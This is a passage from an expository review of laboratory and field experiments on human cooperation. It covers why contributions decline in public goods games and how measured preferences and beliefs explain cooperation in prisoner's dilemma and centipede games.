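Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured both preferences and beliefs. Their 140 students in Zurich played the game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. In one part, each student filled in a strategy-method table with the amount they would give for each average contribution by the others. The experimenters then applied one randomly chosen group member's table to what the other three had given, so students had a reason to fill it in honestly. In the other part, students played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. Before learning the result of each round, they stated how much they expected the others to give, and they earned a little extra if they were close.

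By their tables, 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 percent gave more as others did, but only up to a point, and 10 percent fitted no clear pattern. The average table was roughly

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution,

so a typical student would give only 5.2 tokens if the others gave 10.

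In the ten rounds, students were more generous than their tables implied. The best description of their behaviour was

contribution = 0.242 × amount in table + 0.666 × expected contribution of others − 0.473.

They revised their expectations gradually:

new expectation = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.118.

These equations alone produce a decline. Suppose everyone has the average table and expects the others to give 10. Each gives 7.4, sees that the others did the same, and now expects 8.9. In the second round each gives 6.6 and then expects 7.9, so in the third round each gives 5.8. But if everyone gave exactly what they expected others to give, expectations would fall only from 10 to 9.96 after the first round, and contributions would hardly change.

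Fischbacher and Gächter made the same comparison in simulations that started from the students' own first-round choices. When the simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When they followed the students' tables instead, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the experiment. Replacing every table with the average one made little difference until the last few rounds, so contributions can fall even if nobody is selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions decline because people want to give somewhat less than others do, and that expectations fall only because contributions are falling.

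In this account, false beliefs still make the early cooperation possible. If everyone followed the average table, 1.7 tokens is the only amount they could all give while correctly expecting the others to give the same. The students gave about 8 in the first round, so most of that depended on overly optimistic beliefs about each other.

Differences between people's beliefs might also contribute. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, cite a study by Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith for the idea that conditional cooperators who start with different expectations may fail to coordinate, so that cooperation unravels even without selfish players. But differing beliefs lower the average contribution only if optimists react more strongly to disappointment than pessimists do to good news. If optimists lower their contributions by as much as pessimists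 raise theirs, the average stays the same, as it did in the simulation with exact matching.

### Are the tables preferences?

Fischbacher and Gächter treat the tables as a record of students' preferences, and assume that the students understood the game because everyone had to answer ten control questions correctly. But many people fill in similar tables when their partners are computers, so the tables may partly reflect confusion. The simulation's predictions would be the same either way, since it uses only the numbers in the tables.

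If confusion explains how players fill in the tables, their entries should change as they gain experience. Fischbacher and Gächter had half their sessions fill in the table before the ten rounds and half afterwards, and found no significant difference.

Andreozzi and colleagues had 134 participants play a repeated dilemma in which the first player could transfer 0, 50 or 100 tokens, which the experimenters tripled, and the second player then had the same choice. In every round, each participant filled in a new table stating what they would do as second player after each possible transfer. Their answers changed substantially over the rounds. Growing pessimism about how much the first player would give can't explain this change, because participants answered for every possible transfer and didn't have to guess which one they would receive.

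Even so, many people went from matching the first player to giving nothing, and hardly anyone went the other way. In the last five rounds, only 30 percent of those who began by matching exactly were still doing so most often, while 77 percent of those who began by giving nothing still gave nothing most often.

A conditional cooperator might stop rewarding generous first players because she has learned that most people wouldn't do the same for her. To test this, Andreozzi and colleagues showed some first players all the answers of the person they had met. The decline was about the same as without this information, which suggests that learning which choices earn more was more important. But players' beliefs about how others would respond did predict their own answers, and Andreozzi and colleagues think both kinds of learning probably contributed.

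### Learning from earnings

Most experiments show players both what the others gave and what they themselves earned. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Claire Guérin separated the two in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*. They put 616 people in Switzerland into groups of four that stayed together for nine rounds, with the same payoffs that Fischbacher and Gächter had used. The groups differed only in what players saw after each round:

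| What players saw | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | about 3.4 | 65% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. A player who understands the game can work out her earnings from the contributions, so being told them shouldn't change what she contributes. But showing players their earnings made contributions fall significantly faster. Conditional cooperation alone doesn't explain this, although seeing low earnings might make a disappointed cooperator feel her loss more strongly.

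The players also made one choice with computer partners before the nine rounds and another afterwards. Their contributions to the computers fell from 41 percent of their tokens to between 27 and 35 percent, depending on what they had seen during the rounds. The drop was largest among those who had seen their earnings. A player who was disappointed with other people would have no reason to contribute less to a computer that chooses at random.

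The evidence that others' contributions don't matter is weaker. Players who saw others' contributions reduced their own about 0.9 points per round faster than players who saw nothing. The difference was not significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points, which would be as large as the effect of seeing one's earnings.

Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2009), in *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Good Games*, estimated how much of the decline learning could produce by making everyone confused. Students in Adelaide chose a number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds and saw only what it earned them. They were in fact playing a public goods game in groups of four, but didn't know it. The numbers fell from 53 percent of the maximum to 36 percent. In the standard game, with full instructions, contributions fell from 58 to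 17 percent. The trend was −0.18 tokens per round in the first case and −0.44 in the second, so learning accounts for

0.18/0.44 = 41 percent

of the decline.

Bayer and colleagues call 41 percent of the decline a lower bound for learning, because a confused player who has read the rules should learn faster than someone who knows nothing. They take an upper bound of 100 percent from Houser and Kurzban's experiment, in which giving to computers fell even faster than giving to people. However, 41 percent is a lower bound only if confusion is as common in the standard game as in a game designed to make players confused. If only half the players in the standard game were confused, and they learned as fast as the students who knew nothing, learning would account for about 20 percent of the decline.

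In the experiment's standard game, 32 of 60 students gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. When the same 60 students knew nothing about the game, only four did. Learning from earnings doesn't explain this difference, so the published version, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, concluded that the decline is not purely a result of confusion and learning. But some of the 32 students may have matched the others because they mistakenly believed it would earn them the most, not because they cared about fairness. They could make that mistake only if they knew there were other players.

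### Surprise restarts

If players give little in round ten because they have learned that giving loses them money, they should still know this in round eleven. Andreoni (1988) tested this in *Why Free Ride?* by telling players, after what they thought was the last round, that there was time to play again. Players were in groups of five, each player had 50 tokens, and giving a token cost the giver half a cent. Some players, called Partners, stayed in the same group throughout, while others, called Strangers, changed groups after every round.

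Partners had cut their contributions from about 24 tokens in the first round to 6 in the tenth. After the restart, they gave almost exactly what they had given in the first round. Of the 15 who restarted, six gave the same number of tokens as in round one, five gave more and four gave fewer. Strangers increased their contributions only from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens, and were down to 5.3 two rounds later.

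Andreoni concluded that players had mostly understood the game from the start. He also rejected the idea that selfish players were giving to encourage others to give, because Partners, who had a reason to do that, gave less than Strangers in all ten rounds. He suggested instead that players might be following social norms or taking pleasure in cooperation.

The restart doesn't rule out strategic giving, however. A selfish Partner who expects ten more rounds with the same people has a new reason to build a reputation, even if she gave nothing in what she thought was the last round. A conditional cooperator also has a reason to give again if she expects the others to do the same. Strangers had much less to gain from a reputation, and their giving recovered less and for a shorter time.

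Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, ran two altered versions of the experiment. The recovery disappeared when players couldn't see each other's contributions, but it still occurred when players knew that their partners were computers programmed to copy human decisions. Burton-Chellew attributes the restart effect to a mixture of strategic giving and confusion about the payoffs.

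Hiding contributions removes a selfish player's reason to give, because she can no longer influence the others. But an altruist who gave to set an example loses her reason too, so the first result is stronger evidence that players act strategically than that they are selfish. The second result is harder to reconcile with altruism.

The simplest learning explanation also doesn't easily account for players giving again with computers, since players who had learned that giving never pays would have no reason to restart. They may have learned only that giving had stopped paying, perhaps because they thought it paid when others gave too. They may also have been in the habit of starting generously.

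Restarts have a similar effect outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) follows 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group had to repay a loan jointly in monthly instalments, and if it failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to further credit. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.2 points when the new loan began. After each restart, the share fell faster than before.

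Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor strategy explains this pattern. The borrowers knew the arrangement well, and groups often repaid most of a loan and still lost their credit, which is a poor result even for a selfish person. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying". Motivation may therefore fade even when beliefs don't change. But the lender reminded borrowers of their duties before each new loan, so the reminder may have contributed as much to the recovery as the fresh start did. The game also differs from the usual one, because a selfish borrower should pay if her share decides whether the group keeps its credit.

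### Decline rates in 237 games

If players learn from their earnings, contributions should fall faster in games where the lesson is easier to see. A player who gives more may still earn more than in the previous round, because the others also gave more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured this difficulty by the share of a player's possible range of earnings that she controls herself. If each token given returns m to every member of a group of N people, then her influence is

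(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

The first term, 1 − m, is what she loses if she gives her whole endowment, counted as 1. The second term, m(N − 1), is what she gains if everyone else gives theirs. With four players and a return of 0.4, her influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Raising the return to 0.8 reduces her influence to 8 percent.

To test whether influence affects learning, Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people put coins into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43 percent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. When a higher return or a larger group lowered influence to 11 or 12 percent, contributions were still just over 50 percent at the end. According to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people also learn this way when the other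 players are computers that choose at random.

Burton-Chellew and West then collected results from 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions started at 49 percent and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. They fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own earnings. Influence mattered less when players could see what others in their group had given and earned. That makes sense if players were learning, because the people who give least in a group always earn most, and a player who sees this doesn't need to rely on her own results.

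Burton-Chellew and West compared this explanation, influence, with several in which players care about others. In some, players disliked unfair outcomes, and in others they were more patient with selfish partners when giving did more good. None fitted the data as well as influence, but all of them assumed that the share of conditional cooperators is the same in every game.

That assumption gives defenders of conditional cooperation a good reply. An altruist gives if the weight w that she puts on others' payoffs is above (1 − m)/[m(N − 1)]. Influence is made up of the same two terms and rises with this threshold, so if the threshold is 0.5, influence is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Giving therefore takes less altruism in every game where it is harder to learn that giving loses money. Cooperation could last longer in such games because players learn more slowly or because more of them are willing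 to keep it up, and ranking the games by influence can't show which explanation is right.

The reply implies that contributions should also start higher when the return is higher, but Struwe and colleagues found that doubling the return made no clear difference in a one-round game. It also doesn't explain why influence matters less when players see what others earn, even though they could already work out those earnings from the contributions. It doesn't apply either to games with a return above 1, where giving everything is best for the giver as well as the group. In the ten such games that Burton-Chellew and West found, contributions started at only 66 percent and tended to rise faster where players had more influence. Players who understood such a game would give everything whether they were selfish or altruistic, though spiteful players might hold some back.

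Experiments that group cooperative people together provide better support for conditional cooperation. Andreozzi and colleagues report that contributions in such groups commonly stay high throughout. Confused selfish players should learn that giving loses them money whoever their partners are, while conditional cooperators have no reason to stop if the others keep giving. Burton-Chellew and West object that sorting people can change which choice earns the most. For example, a selfish player may have good reason to give if giving gets her into a more generous group. This objection is weaker when experimenters sort people only once, using choices they made before they knew about the sorting.

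## What players want and expect when each is measured

An experimenter who sees only choices has to make assumptions about either what players want or what they believe. Experimenters can instead measure both by paying people for honest answers, then check whether each person's choice follows from her answers.

### Utilities and beliefs in a one-shot dilemma

Healy measured what 150 students wanted and expected in five games, one of which was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Players got $10 each if both cooperated and $5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the cooperator got $1.

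Healy measured how much a student liked an outcome by having her compare it with a gamble. For example, she could have $15 for herself and $1 for the other player, or a chance of $20 for each of them. The probability at which she switched to the gamble is her utility for that outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other player's choice had no effect on either option, so her expectations about him didn't matter. Healy measured those expectations separately, by offering her a choice between $20 if he cooperated and a known chance of $20. Healy paid students for one randomly chosen answer or game, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

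About two thirds of the students preferred the results of defecting whatever the other player did. The table shows what 144 students chose, and what their own utilities and beliefs recommended:

| Preference, according to stated utilities | Best choice, given her belief | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | 18 | 79 |
| Cooperate only with a cooperator | Cooperate | 15 | 5 |
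| Cooperate only with a cooperator | Defect | 3 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | 8 | 6 |
| Cooperate only with a defector | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperate only with a defector | Defect | 0 | 1 |

Of the 45 cooperators, 24 (53 percent) made their best choice. Of the other 21, 18 preferred to defect whatever the other player did, so no belief about the other player's choice can explain their cooperation. Only 16 of the 45 held a belief about the other player that made cooperation their best choice. False beliefs about the other player's choice can therefore account for at most about a third of cooperation in this game, and for less if some of those beliefs were true.

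Healy thinks the 18 valued the act of cooperating, whatever it led to. The utilities would not include this warm glow, because they cover only the payments. But these students may also have misread which choice led to which payment, or felt that their choice could sway the other player's. Some probably made decision errors, since a warm glow can't explain why 13 of the 37 students who should have cooperated, given their own preferences and beliefs, defected.

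Most of these departures cancel out in the total. If everyone had made their best choice, 37 students would have cooperated instead of 45, lowering the cooperation rate from 31 percent to 26.

The utilities are also evidence against simple altruism, in which a player adds the other's payoff to her own with a fixed weight w. Cooperating with a cooperator costs her $5 and gives him $9, so she will do it only if w is above 0.56. Cooperating with a defector costs her $4 and gives him $10, so w only has to be above 0.4. A player whose w is between these values should therefore cooperate only with defectors. Only four students had that preference, while 29 wanted to cooperate only with cooperators. Inequity aversion fits those 29 better. Defecting against a cooperator earns a player an extra $5 but puts her $14 ahead of him, so she will prefer to cooperate if each dollar of advantage bothers her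 more than losing about 36 cents would.

### Selfish players who know about altruists

Healy took the same measurements in a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing to pass or end the game. In one version, a player who passed lost only $1 if the other player then ended the game, while the other player gained $6. In 44 percent of cases, players' utilities made passing the better choice whatever happened on the next two moves. The last time people played this version, no game ended before the fourth move.

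A selfish player in this version should pass if she thinks the other player has more than a one in six chance of passing back. More than half of the players without altruistic preferences put that chance above 39 percent, which is roughly how often altruists alone would pass. These selfish, well-informed players cooperated because of other people's altruism.

In another version, whoever ended the game took nearly all the money, so passing could cost a player $14 or more. Altruistic preferences fell to 9 percent of cases, and 68 percent of first movers ended the game immediately. Anyone whose w is between one sixth and three quarters would look like an altruist in the first version and a selfish player in the second.

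Selfish players might have expected others to pass by mistake instead of out of altruism. To check, Healy explained what it means for a choice to follow from a person's utilities and beliefs, then asked players how likely the other player's choice was to meet that standard. If they were counting on mistakes, players who expected more passing should have thought the other player less likely to be rational. On the fifth move, the correlation between expecting passing and believing the other player was rational was instead positive, at 0.41, but there were too few observations for it to be significant.

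Altruism plays a larger role in this result than in the findings of Iriberri and colleagues, who inferred motives from choices in 16 centipede games. The payoffs may explain part of the difference, since few other games offer one player six dollars for every dollar the other risks.

### Replying to a known choice

In a sequential dilemma, the second player sees the first player's choice before making her own. She doesn't have to guess what he will do, so her reply shows what she wants, as long as she understands the game and doesn't make an error.

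In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), 96 students in Zurich made choices as both first and second player before learning which role they would have. Mutual cooperation gave each player 30 points, and mutual defection gave each 10. If only one player cooperated, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 5. Each student chose a reply to cooperation, a reply to defection and a first move, then estimated how likely a second player was to cooperate after each possible first move.

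| Replies as second player | Students | Cooperated as first player | Expected cooperation in reply to cooperation | Expected cooperation in reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 45 | 29% | 35% | 21% |
| Copy the first player | 36 | 92% | 67% | 12% |
| Always cooperate | 9 | 78% | 61% | 19% |
| Do the opposite | 6 | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| Everyone | 96 | 56% | 49% | 20% |

In fact 47 percent of students cooperated in reply to cooperation and 16 percent in reply to defection, so average beliefs were only slightly too optimistic.

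Simple altruism again predicts the wrong pattern. If the second player cooperates with a cooperator, she gives up 20 points and he gains 25, so an altruist would do it only if w, the weight she puts on his points, is above 0.8. If she cooperates with a defector, she gives up only 5 points and he gains 40, so a w above 0.125 is enough. An altruist with a w between these values would do the opposite of the first player, but only six students did this. No value of w would make her copy the first player, as 36 students did.

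The beliefs help to explain the first moves. Let a be the chance that the second player rewards cooperation, and b the chance that he cooperates after a defection. A selfish first player expects 5 + 25a points from cooperating and 10 + 40b from defecting, so she should cooperate if

a > 0.2 + 1.6b.

With the true rates, a is 0.47 and the right-hand side is about 0.46, so a selfish and well-informed player should cooperate, but only by a narrow margin. The average conditional cooperator estimated a at 0.67 and needed it to be above 0.39 for cooperating to earn more points. The average student who always defected as second player estimated it at 0.35 and needed it to be above 0.54. These expectations would lead the two groups to opposite first moves even if everyone cared only about points.

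In the experiment, the students who rewarded cooperation were three times as likely to cooperate first as those who never rewarded it. This pattern had puzzled economists when they had no data on beliefs. Inequity-averse people hate being exploited, so if their beliefs are accurate, they should be less willing than selfish people to cooperate first.

### Which preferences fit best?

Miettinen and colleagues tested six descriptions of what people want: self-interest, simple altruism, inequity aversion, conditional welfare, reciprocity and Kantian morality. Under conditional welfare, a player cares more about the other player when she is ahead of him. Reciprocity is the same, except that she cares less about him if he has defected. Under Kantian morality, she gives some weight to what she would earn if he followed the same strategy as she does.

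They fitted each model separately to the four groups in the table above. The first column below shows how many students always made choices consistent with the model, given their stated beliefs. A model that permits almost any behaviour does well on this measure without explaining much, so the second column subtracts the share of possible behaviour that the model permits. The third column is a statistical measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, and lower numbers are better.

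| Model | Students explained | Score after subtraction | Penalised fit (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Simple altruism | 40% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 53% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 76% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 76% | 0.26 | 218 |
| Kantian morality | 70% | 0.33 | 289 |

Which model does best depends on the measure, and 96 people making three choices each are too few to settle the question. But simple altruism comes last on two of the three measures, and most of the models in which a player's concern for others depends on the situation do much better.

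The Kantian model's formula has the same form as Daley and Sadowski's formula for magical thinking, in which a player acts as if the other might copy her choice. When both players move at once, the two can't be told apart, although one describes a moral preference and the other resembles a false belief. Their predictions differ once a player knows what the other has done, because she can no longer hope to influence him but can still want to follow a rule she would like everyone to follow. Almost half of the Zurich students rewarded a cooperator, which a hope of influence can't explain.

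### Expecting others to be like oneself

People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, a bias that psychologists call the false consensus effect. To measure it, Miettinen and colleagues modelled a first player's belief as

expected cooperation = 0.53 × true rate + 0.27 × own reply + 0.19 × optimism.

Her own reply counts as 1 if she would cooperate as the second player and 0 if she would not. The optimism term increases with how much she would gain if he cooperated, relative to the sums involved. This term helps explain why students who always defected in reply to defection still expected 21 percent of others to cooperate.

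The formula implies that, other things being equal, a player who rewards cooperation will expect 27 percentage points more of it than one who doesn't. This difference may be rational, because the social projection that Krueger and colleagues describe would justify a gap of 33 points for a player who knows nothing about other people.

Projection also affects what people think others want. In Healy's centipede games, selfish players usually guessed that their partner was selfish (78 percent of cases), and altruistic players usually guessed that theirs was altruistic (67 percent).

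In an experiment at a Spanish university, 162 students first took a test of abstract reasoning and decided how much of €10 to give a stranger. The experimenters then sorted them into four groups by whether their altruism and reasoning scores were high or low. Each student played ten one-shot dilemmas within their own group, without knowing how the groups had been formed. Generous students with low reasoning scores were the most optimistic about their partners from the first game. They also predicted their partners' choices less accurately in the early games. Generous students with high reasoning scores were more cautious, which suggests that altruism doesn't always make people optimistic.

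Optimism didn't explain all of altruism's effect on cooperation. Among students with the same expectations, those who had given more to the stranger were still more likely to cooperate in the one-shot games. But even the generous students almost never cooperated when they expected a defection, doing so in fewer than 3 percent of their decisions. To cooperate, most of them seem to have needed both concern for others and an expectation that their partner would cooperate.

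### Sorting players into types

In repeated games, a player's motives are harder to infer because selfish players have reasons to cooperate too. Chakraborty dealt with this by shrinking the payoffs each round. In the main experiment, 90 students in Vancouver played five-round dilemmas. For some, each round was worth three quarters of the previous one, and for others only a quarter. With the faster decline, exploiting a cooperator in the last round gained a player less than one cent.

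A selfish player gains nothing by cooperating in the last round, however small the stakes. Simple altruism doesn't predict more cooperation at low stakes either, because the cost to the player and the benefit to the other shrink together. But if a player gets a fixed satisfaction from cooperating, or from mutual cooperation, that satisfaction will outweigh the money once the stakes are small enough. Consistent with this, last-round cooperation was higher when the stakes declined faster, at 23 percent against 12 percent. First-round cooperation was lower, at 27 percent against 41 percent, as expected when players have less to gain from a reputation.

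People also make more errors when errors cost them little, but that can't fully explain their cooperation. A selfish player who doesn't care about a fraction of a cent should cooperate at most half the time, but with the faster decline, players who had both cooperated in round four did so again in round five 93 percent of the time. Players rarely cooperated with someone who had just defected, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply get a warm glow from cooperating.

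Chakraborty then used a mixture model, which assumes that each person belongs to one of several types and finds the shares that make everyone's choices most likely. The estimates were:

| Type | Share of players |
|---|---|
| Selfish, but may cooperate for the sake of a reputation | 40–49% |
| Efficiency-seeking: gets a fixed satisfaction from mutual cooperation | 36–45% |
| Altruistic: gives weight to the other's payoff | 6–20% |
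| Dutiful: gets a warm glow from cooperating | 1–4% |

In a single round at full stakes, the efficiency-seekers would defect even if they were certain that the other player would cooperate. The model puts their satisfaction at about 300 units of the laboratory's currency, while exploiting a cooperator brought an extra 600. The shares also depend on assumptions about beliefs, because Chakraborty asked players what they believed only at the start of each game and had to estimate their later beliefs together with their preferences.

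When players have a good selfish reason to cooperate, measured altruism is a poor predictor of who will. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) reports on 278 people who played dilemmas with no fixed last round and then decided how much to give a stranger. The returns to cooperation differed between groups. Generous people cooperated more only in the group where the returns were too low to sustain cooperation among selfish players. In all groups, a large majority said that their own long-term earnings mattered more than helping their partner or doing what was right.

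Cooperation was not linked to generosity in the Spanish students' ten-round games either, even though backward induction rules out cooperation among selfish players in such games. The students may have cooperated for the sake of their reputations, or because they were too optimistic about how long their partners would keep cooperating.

### Do beliefs become more accurate?

If players cooperate because of mistaken beliefs about others, experience should gradually correct those beliefs. Gill and Rosokha (2024) found in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that beliefs become more accurate with practice. In their experiment, 394 students played 25 games with changing partners and no fixed last round. For each game, the students picked one of ten strategies, such as Tit-for-Tat or always defecting. In the first and last games, they also estimated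 how many others would choose each strategy.

The students' average beliefs were fairly accurate even before they had played anyone, and most picked a strategy that would earn a good return if their beliefs were right. Gill and Rosokha report that, as the students played, those who scored high on a measure of trust reacted more strongly to cooperative partners, while those who scored low reacted more strongly to uncooperative ones. By the end, the trusting players were more optimistic and cooperated more often. Cooperation can be profitable in a game like this, so their optimism was not necessarily a mistake.

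In games with a known last round, a small error in players' beliefs can matter a great deal. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* reports on experienced players of eight-round dilemmas. Those who had cooperated with their partner for seven rounds put the chance of cooperation in the eighth below 60 percent, compared with over 95 percent in a game that might continue. They clearly understood that the end was different, but players were still slightly too optimistic about the last few rounds. For 80 percent of players, the best strategy given their beliefs was more cooperative than the one that would have earned the most. This is direct evidence that mistaken beliefs about others help sustain cooperation, even among experienced players whose beliefs are mostly accurate.

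### Can the answers be trusted?

Asking people what they expect may change what they do. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite an experiment by Croson in which players who first guessed their partner's choice cooperated about 30 percent less than players who made no guess. Healy repeated the one-shot dilemma with 60 students who were asked no questions. They cooperated 33 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 30 percent rate among players who answered questions. But a fall as large as Croson's would have been only about 10 percentage points here, and could easily go undetected with groups of this size.

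Asking players about their beliefs after they choose avoids this problem, but a player who has just defected may justify her choice by saying she expected the other to defect. Miettinen and colleagues asked in this order, so the false consensus they measured may partly reflect such justification. They also paid students for both their choices and the accuracy of their beliefs. A cautious student might have hedged by cooperating but stating a low chance that the other player would cooperate, so that she earned something either way.

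Even the preferences players report can shift during a game. When Healy had other students play the dilemma in sequence, second players reported more selfish utilities if the first player had defected. They may have become less generous towards someone who had let them down, or adjusted their answers to fit the move they were about to make. Either way, their answers didn't describe a fixed preference they had brought to the game.

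The form of the choice also affects how closely beliefs and actions appear to match. Heuer and Orland had 97 students in Potsdam each play ten others at once. Students who had to treat all ten alike cooperated 75 percent of the time, and the correlation between their choices and their beliefs was 0.14, which was not significant. The correlation was 0.40 among those who could cooperate with some and defect on others, and they cooperated 60 percent of the time. When people have only two options, players with quite different expectations make the same choice, so a weak correlation doesn't show that expectations are unimportant.

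Changing people's beliefs would be a stronger test than asking about them. If an experimenter told the players in Healy's one-shot dilemma that only 30 percent of people cooperate, conditional cooperators who had expected more cooperation should switch to defecting, while those who always prefer to cooperate should keep cooperating. The 18 cooperators who preferred the results of defection should also keep cooperating if they enjoy the act itself. If they had instead misread the payoff table, the experimenter would need to correct that misreading.
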